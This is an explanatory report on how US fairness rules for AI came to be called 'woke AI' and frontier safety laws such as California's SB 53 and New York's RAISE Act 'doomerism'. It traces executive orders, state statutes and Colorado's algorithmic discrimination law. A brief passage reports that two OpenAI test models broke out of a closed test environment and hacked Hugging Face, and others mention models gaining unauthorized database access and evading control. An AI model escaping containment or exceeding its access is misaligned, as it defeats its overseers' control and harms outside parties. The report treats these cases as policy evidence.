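# How AI fairness rules came to be called "woke AI" and frontier AI safety rules "doomerism", and whether the two labels have merged

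## The two kinds of rule and the labels attached to them

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has stalled on writing one, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and the states have gone ahead on their own. Two kinds of rule have drawn hostile labels. A fairness rule requires makers or users of AI to prevent, test for or disclose discrimination in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. A frontier safety rule requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess, disclose or reduce the risk of catastrophe. Critics call fairness rules "woke AI" and frontier safety rules "doomerism". They also describe frontier safety rules as "regulatory capture" by particular AI companies.

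Such labels can contribute to partisan coding, in which people come to see a policy as belonging to one party and so judge it by party loyalty as well as by content. A rule on hiring software and a rule on bioweapons risk have little in common as law, but if both acquire the same partisan coding, a legislator may vote against either one simply because it is "AI regulation". This report examines whether the two labels merged in this way between 2022 and late 2026.

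### What a fairness rule requires

A fairness rule usually applies to the company that builds a decision-making system, to the employer, lender or landlord that uses it, or to both. Typical duties are to test the system for unequal results, tell people that software was used in a decision about them, and give them a way to contest that decision. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is a narrow example. An employer that screens candidates with automated tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Colorado passed a much broader statute in 2024 and has since replaced it.

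AI fairness rules address algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system leads to unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group or an unlawful unequal effect on it. Civil rights law defines these groups by race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. A rejected applicant can rarely see this harm, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares the outcomes for many applicants.

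That kind of counting underlies the idea of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a program screens job applicants and selects 50 of 100 from one group and 30 of 100 from another. Dividing the lower selection rate, 0.3, by the higher, 0.5, gives a ratio of 0.6. Under a 1978 federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign of disparate impact. The program would have to select 40 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

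A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that anybody broke the law. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other, the ratio is also 0.6, and the difference could easily be luck. An employer can also defend a practice by showing that the job requires what the practice measures. Much of the quarrel over fairness rules is about whether it does. Raising the lower selection rate overrides accurate predictions if the program's scores predict job performance equally well for both groups, but it removes an error if the scores depend on something irrelevant, such as a postcode or a gap in employment. An auditor cannot tell from the ratio alone which is the case.

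Some laws on AI at work fall outside the definition of a fairness rule. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on September 30, 2026 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The act binds users of AI, as fairness rules do, but it targets unreviewed decisions, which can hurt any worker.

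### What a frontier safety rule requires

Frontier safety rules apply to a handful of companies. *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts their focus on catastrophic harm with that of most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

California enacted the country's first such law, *SB 53*, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *SB 53* covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties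 under the law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
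- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments. By default, it must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only a short report of basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents",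 and none may retaliate against safety staff who disclose a serious danger.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for a model, and no official approves a model before release. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the logic is that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

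New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that its broad obligations weren't specific enough, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeats most of California's definitions word for word. Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter.

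| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
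| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's regulator also has broad power to write further rules, which California's lacks. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has enacted what AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as the third frontier law. Unlike the other two, the Illinois law requires an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own policies.

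These laws are modest compared with the disasters they describe. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a "large" developer's revenue, and legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

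### Woke AI, doomers and regulatory capture

"Woke" began in Black American English as a word for alertness to racial injustice, and conservatives later used it as an insult for left-wing views on race and gender. "Woke AI" has two senses. Critics use it for chatbots that give left-leaning answers. In a well-known case from February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War, and it showed some of them as Black or Asian. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Critics also use "woke AI" for laws that they say force left-wing values on AI, chiefly by holding companies responsible for unequal outcomes.

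Speakers often switch between the two senses, but the two complaints need different evidence. A program that ranks résumés doesn't answer political questions, and a duty to audit it doesn't change what a chatbot says about history. Google's own design choices, not a state fairness rule, led Gemini to draw those soldiers. Critics connect the two complaints by arguing that in both cases somebody alters a model's output for the sake of balance between groups. That describes some remedies for disparate impact fairly well, but not a duty to tell applicants that software screened them.

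A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The label is mostly hostile, though some people accept it. People who call a law doomerism mean that it rests on speculative fears. That is only partly true of SB 53. Its threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, which a large enough cyberattack would reach, so a supporter need not believe in extinction. The clause on models that evade control comes closest to what doomers fear. Even there, the charge of speculation was easier to make in 2023 than it is now. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors count models' unauthorized access to outside databases among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented.

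Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve a regulated firm, for example by burdening its rivals more. An accusation of capture implies that someone stands to profit from a rule, whereas an accusation of doomerism treats the rule's advocates as sincere but mistaken. Both can apply to the same rule, since sincere alarm may help a company hide what it has to gain.

The frontier statutes seem poorly suited to crushing small competitors, because the heaviest duties and all the civil fines fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is more plausible that they favor the major developers over growing rivals. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little work for them, while a rival that grows past the threshold has to set up the whole compliance process. OpenAI's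 request for a stronger SB 53 may reflect lessons from an alarming incident or a preference for rules it can easily meet. Determining its motives would require evidence beyond the text of the law.

### Four tests of merging

Merging here means treating fairness rules and frontier safety rules as one target. This could happen among politicians but not voters, or in speeches but not statutes, so a single measure is not enough.

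One way to test whether the labels have merged is to look at who uses them. If the same officials, investors and commentators denounce both "woke AI" and "doomers", that is evidence of merging. Critics who oppose one kind of rule but ignore or support the other are evidence against it. An example would be a senator who wanted to end bias audits but keep catastrophe reports.

Legal texts give firmer evidence, because drafters have to specify what they want removed. An executive order or bill that targets both kinds of rule suggests that the labels have merged, while one that targets one kind and spares the other suggests that they remain separate. Broadly worded texts are harder to interpret, because they can reach both kinds of rule without showing that their drafters objected to each. For example, President Trump's order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws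 that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT judged that the California and New York frontier laws could be prime targets. The same problem arises when a bill preempts all state AI rules at once, meaning that federal law would displace them.

A third test is whether the two kinds of rule survive or fall together. If legislatures repeal one and keep the other, the rules look like separate targets. By June 2026 the evidence leaned that way. Governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, while the Illinois frontier bill had just passed with nearly unanimous support, as ABC News reported. But the frontier laws that passed were mild, and legislators may have accepted them because they required little of developers, not because the doomer label had failed to persuade them.

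The last test is public opinion. If the labels have merged, voters should divide along the same party lines on both kinds of rule. A wide gap between Republicans and Democrats on fairness rules and a narrow one on frontier rules would be evidence that the labels are separate. The size of the gaps also matters, because two equally narrow gaps would not indicate partisan opposition to AI regulation. Roll calls are a weaker guide to public opinion. SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors and passed California's senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), whereas almost all legislators in both parties supported the similar bill in Illinois.

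### The factions

Party affiliation alone does not predict who will attack which rule. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts AI politics into six groups. One, the pragmatists, mainly shapes the text of bills. The other five appear throughout the disputes over both kinds of rule.

The technology right consists largely of venture capitalists and technology executives. They expect AI to bring abundance, believe regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and want one federal law to override state AI laws. AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers need binding rules now. Both groups fund campaigns in both parties through separate Democratic and Republican committees.

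AI ethics advocates are the natural supporters of fairness rules because they are concerned with the harm that AI systems already do, especially discrimination. Some of them have argued for years that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, so scorn for doomers has never come only from the right. AI populists on the left say the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry's money. MAGA populists, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", share the president's party with the technology right but distrust the big technology companies. Gage finds that they side with the left's AI populists against the technology right on data centers.

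## Federal executive orders from Biden to Trump: fairness language removed, frontier testing kept

President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in 2023, contained both fairness and frontier safety provisions. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without Congress, as President Donald Trump did on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His officials then had to decide which parts of Biden's work to rebuild, and those choices show their priorities more clearly than the repeal does.

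### How "woke AI" became a charge against rules

The Biden administration linked AI to civil rights in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding list of principles for automated systems that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on October 4, 2022. One principle was protection from algorithmic discrimination, including "proactive equity assessments as part of the system design", as quoted in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). Susan Rice, Biden's domestic policy adviser, presented the Blueprint as part of the president's promise to advance equity, according to the White House (2022).

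Complaints about chatbots began separately. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks conservatives were sharing answers they considered left-wing. That December the entrepreneur Elon Musk, criticizing companies' choices rather than a government rule, warned on Twitter of "the danger of training AI to be woke".

The earliest clear uses of the "woke" label against a rule date from February 2023. On February 16 Biden signed a general order on racial equity, *Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (White House, 2023). One clause required agencies that design, buy or use AI to do so "in a manner that advances equity". The same day Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the order threatened any AI company that "isn't completely woke", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Five days later Christopher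 Rufo, an activist known for his campaign against critical race theory, wrote that the order had "a special mandate for woke AI", in a post reproduced by the conservative blog Power Line. Fox News (2023) collected similar reactions, including a call for Republicans to root out the "social cancer" behind the order.

Carl overstated the order's reach. The equity clause applied to the government's own systems, although Biden also told agencies' civil rights offices to address algorithmic discrimination, and that work could affect private companies. None of these critics was attacking safety tests, which the order did not cover.

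A year later, Google's Gemini became critics' best example. Besides the wartime soldiers, it drew Black and Asian men as founders of the United States, according to an NPR report carried in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). Google apologized and explained that it had overcorrected for diversity, even in "cases that should clearly not show a range". Critics could then cite a company's own admission that adjusting a model for diversity had produced false pictures.

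### Biden's combined order

Biden signed his main AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). One of its eight principles was "advancing equity and civil rights". To carry it out, Biden told the Labor Department to write guidance on discrimination by federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to write guidance on tenant screening. He told the health department to plan how to check whether automated benefit systems "achieve equitable and just outcomes". He also encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they supervise to test their lending models for disparities between groups.

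The frontier provisions covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Biden's examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. He used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to make developers of such models report to the Commerce Department. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

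Until the department chose its own threshold, the duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure California later wrote into SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The frontier provisions were stricter because they required companies to report, whereas most of the equity provisions required agencies to write guidance or only encouraged them to act. Some of the equity work did lead to binding law. Defense One (2024) credited the order with a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. Biden's order also combined the two subjects in places. Its definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behavior, so a test for racial bias and a test for bioweapons advice both counted.

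### What critics objected to

The first objections were economic. On the day Biden signed the order, The Washington Times (2023) reported that technology companies and free-market advocates accused him of smothering innovation. The provision the article described was the requirement to share test results with the government.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's decision to act without Congress "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan work on a law. That may explain part of the partisan hostility, but Rufo and Carl had attacked an AI equity rule eight months before Biden signed the order.

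Trump gave a different reason, free speech, when he promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. In their 2024 platform, Republicans pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing" instead. They named no provision of the order, though the charge about innovation fits its reporting duties and the charge about left-wing ideas fits its equity sections.

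On July 31, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to rescind Biden's order. In his opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding a new bureaucracy that promises to prevent disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". Cruz called this regulatory capture and dismissed the existential dangers as "all theoretical". His accusation covered both fairness rules and frontier safety rules.

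Cruz also questioned RAND, a research organization, about its part in drafting the order and its federal grants on misinformation and AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda*. A columnist in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, later objected to the order's "sections for equity, climate change, and hypothetical existential risks".

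After the repeal, Alexandr Wang, a Trump supporter and the head of the AI company Scale, called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

### From repeal to renaming

The repeal ended the equity instructions and the reporting duties together. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) described it as a reversal of Biden's infrastructure for testing frontier models. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It ordered officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) pointed out that it did not identify which of those policies were holding AI back. At the end of January 2025, the administration had not distinguished fairness rules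 from frontier safety rules.

Vice President JD Vance combined the complaints at an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that he wanted AI to remain free of "ideological bias". He also argued that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it will benefit the public or the incumbent. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

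Britain also refused. Days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). Its Labour government thus separated security from fairness without campaigning against "woke AI".

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Some conservatives suspected the institute of policing speech. In March 2025 the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested any of the institute's correspondence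 with outside partners that contained words such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias".

That month NIST sent those partners a revised cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also removed work on tracing the origin of content and labeling synthetic content. These details come from *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED report reposted by the EMEA Tribune. The agreement is the strongest textual evidence in this case of the two labels merging, because whoever revised it had to delete each term separately and chose to delete "AI safety" as well as "AI fairness".

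In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as NBC News reported in *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The center continued to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it could still make voluntary testing agreements with developers.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, openly separated fairness from frontier safety. It told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It also assigned the renamed center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It called for a defense research program on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on methods for keeping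 AI systems under control. Under the plan, institutions with federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Safety advocates had long wanted such measures.

NIST's network of outside partners slowly went through a similar change. In May 2026 the agency dropped "Safety Institute" from the network's name, and it expected work to resume in earnest that August, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. One of the six planned groups was a restarted one on chemical and biological security. Another still has "Bias Effects" in its title and covers misinformation, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. Members may publicly describe the network only with an approved statement, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI.

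### The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"

Trump signed this order on the day of the Action Plan. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported. The text, which the government published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is narrower than that remark. It allows agencies to buy only those large language models, the models behind chatbots, whose developers follow two principles:

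- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

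The order covers only government purchasing, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A vendor can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing to the agency, for example, its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. If a vendor breaks the contract's terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

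Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores.

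For more sensitive uses, an agency can request the results of bias tests. One method is to give the model pairs of prompts that ask matching questions about opposing political sides, then compare the answers. An agency can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with any non-federal government's rules, which would include a state fairness rule. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the director extends it. Vought repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI".

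Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. On May 8, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave contract officers a model clause. By default, a contractor's system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and keep records of its "bias and fairness testing". Before a purchase, officials must consider the system's effects on civil rights. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that does not correct a violation. The clause does not apply to the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories.

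An order against "woke AI" led to a clause that requires tests for demographic bias, much as a fairness rule would. The department's staff evidently did not think such testing violated neutrality.

A government-wide contract clause took longer. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By June it was seeking comments on a milder version that would cap what vendors pay for removing a model and give them a chance to fix violations before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

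### What the administration deleted and what it kept

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump, by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | "Equity and civil rights" | Freedom from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" |
| Hiring, housing, lending and benefits | Instructions to agencies on discrimination | Revoked |
| Bias in models the government buys | Red-teaming includes tests for discriminatory outputs | Vendors must meet a neutrality standard; the Energy Department also requires demographic tests |
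| Labels for synthetic content | Federal work on labels and provenance | Removed from NIST's partner agreement |
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | Mandatory | Revoked |
| Government tests of frontier models | AI Safety Institute, through voluntary agreements | Same work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Biological and chemical risks | Evaluation tools and testing | Kept as security work |

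The Trump administration treated frontier work better than fairness work, but it did not keep a frontier safety rule in the strict sense. The only general federal one, the reporting requirement, ended with Biden's order. The government kept its ability to test models with the developers' consent, an arrangement companies had little reason to oppose.

### Does the order remove a viewpoint or impose one?

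Trump justified the order by saying that ideological requirements make models less accurate. He cited one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. He argued that a government that relies on these systems must not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

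The argument is strongest for historical images, where there is a correct answer and Google admitted that its model got it wrong. It is weaker against fairness rules, which had no part in the Gemini pictures. The administration did not apply the argument to state fairness laws until December 2025, in its order against state AI regulation.

Critics reply that Trump is imposing a viewpoint of his own. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) calls the order an ideological filter that threatens free speech and is too vague for developers to know how to comply. As one example, it cites letters in which Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, accused four technology companies of disregarding "objective historical facts" after their chatbots ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey was not enforcing the federal order, but his letters illustrate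 the risk that an official who dislikes a judgment, such as a ranking of presidents, will call it a factual error.

This objection has some force because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI, and a model may need to discuss both to truthfully answer a question about hiring research. Vought left DEI out of the guidance, which reduces this conflict between the two principles. The option of disclosing a judgment instead of removing it also reduces the conflict.

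What the neutrality principle requires also depends on intent. AI scholars told NPR there was no proof that any major company had deliberately designed its chatbot to give liberal answers. If they are right, the order's ban on intentional bias would apply to few models. The Energy Department's clause is stricter on this point because it prohibits systematic favoritism, even if unintentional.

NPR also found that critics of "woke AI" were selective in what they criticized. Few right-wing commentators reacted when Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades in July 2025. Days later, the Defense Department awarded xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Both events preceded the order, so they are evidence of what its supporters focused on, but not of how the government enforced it.

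Figà-Talamanca (2025), in *The US's Action Plan to "Prevent Woke AI"*, suspects that the label is a pretext for speeding up development by removing safeguards. The administration dropped the equity provisions and the reporting duty, which supports that suspicion. But it also put new duties on vendors and planned more research on controlling AI, which a wish to deregulate would not explain on its own.

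### The case against the four tests

The evidence on the first test, the speakers, points toward merging, since Cruz and Vance each attacked both kinds of rule in a single speech. But Cruz did not use the labels interchangeably. As committee chairman, he later called the Future of Privacy Forum, which he accused of promoting state AI regulation, a "woke AI nonprofit". His complaint in *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* (Senate Commerce Committee) was about speech and "embedding DEI principles in AI code", not about exaggerated catastrophes.

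From July 2025 onward, the legal texts treat fairness and frontier safety differently. The repeal and NIST's partner agreement covered both subjects, but the Action Plan singled out fairness language for deletion and gave frontier testing a larger role. The plan deserves more weight than the agreement because it was a considered statement of White House policy.

The provisions also fared differently, though the difference was smaller than in the language. Republicans could accept frontier testing under another name because it had a national security justification. Equity had no such justification, and Trump was already removing it from the rest of the government. But the mandatory duties on frontier developers were dropped along with the equity provisions, which suggests that the administration objected to compulsion as well as to "wokeness".

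The executive orders provide almost no evidence about public opinion. The closest evidence is the July 2024 vote on Cruz's amendment, which the committee blocked 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The amendment would have rescinded Biden's whole order, so the vote does not show which provisions the senators objected to.

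## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, from signature to replacement

Biden's and Trump's orders mostly instructed federal agencies, but Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 set a fairness rule for private companies. Critics came to treat it as the leading example of a state law mandating "woke AI". Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it in August 2025 and replaced it with a much weaker law in May 2026.

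### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions were those concerning education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A chatbot that only answered questions was not high-risk if its use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but it became high-risk once someone relied on it for a consequential decision such as hiring.

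Developers of these systems and the companies that used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, requires a company to take the precautions that a sensible company would take, but not to prevent every harm. If a company met the act's more specific requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

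Suppose a software company sells a retail chain a program that ranks job applicants. The act would have required these steps:

1. The software company gives the retailer documents on the program's purpose, the kinds of data that trained it, its known limits, and how the company tested for discrimination and reduced it. It also publishes a summary of how it manages those risks.
2. The retailer adopts a risk management policy that is reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as NIST's.
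3. The retailer completes an impact assessment. This describes the program's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the retailer has done about that risk. The retailer repeats the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.
4. Before the program helps to decide on an applicant, the retailer tells the applicant about it.
5. If the retailer rejects the applicant, it gives the main reasons, including what the program contributed and which data it used. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where that is technically feasible.
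6. If the retailer discovers that the program has discriminated, it notifies the attorney general within 90 days. A software company that makes the same discovery must also warn its other known customers.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the policy and the assessment under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Companies that found and fixed their own violations had a defense if they also followed a recognized framework, such as the latest version of NIST's. Colorado's fairness rule therefore depended partly on a text that a hostile administration could rewrite. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration later told NIST to do so.

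The most disputed clause exempted from the definition of algorithmic discrimination the use of a system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A retailer could therefore use software to find places to advertise jobs to women. It is less clear whether the clause covers choosing among people who have already applied. "Expanding" a pool suggests recruitment rather than selection, but in a program with limited places, the "participant pool" might be the people selected.

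### The votes and the governor's reservations

The House passed the bill 41 to 22, with about six Democrats joining most Republicans in opposing it, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The Senate passed it 28 to 7, with six Republicans and one Democrat opposed. Republicans held 12 Senate seats at the time, so about half of them voted for the law, which a Republican administration later called "woke".

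Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, had written the bill with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who sponsored an identical one there. They hoped that other states or Congress would copy it. Near the end of the session, Connecticut's governor, also a Democrat, promised to veto Maroney's bill, and Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his own and making Colorado the only state with such a law. Polis's staff wanted a task force instead, while the attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

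Polis, who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the bill "with reservations". In his signing letter he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation and deter competition. He hoped that the law would start a national discussion and that legislators would use the 21 months before it took effect to improve it.

Polis also objected that, while antidiscrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". That overstates the difference, because the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that federal employment law also forbids practices with an unintended disparate impact unless the job justifies them. Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. Still, Polis had identified the feature that the Justice Department would attack two years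 later, without calling it "woke".

### Two objections, and which came first

Businesses objected to the bill's cost before Polis signed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association warned that it would hold back innovation, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that some of these opponents urged a veto. After the bill passed, R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* predicted that impact assessments and other "red tape" would hit small and open-source developers hardest.

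Leading Democrats soon made the same case. In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser issued a joint statement promising revisions to the law. On May 5, 2025, Polis and Weiser joined a U.S. senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, in asking legislators to delay the law until January 2027 so that it would not drive business out of the state. That August Weiser called the law "really problematic".

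Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, objected to how it worked but did not reject its purpose. In *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*, Weiser (2025) called it Colorado's "Anti-Discrimination in AI Law".

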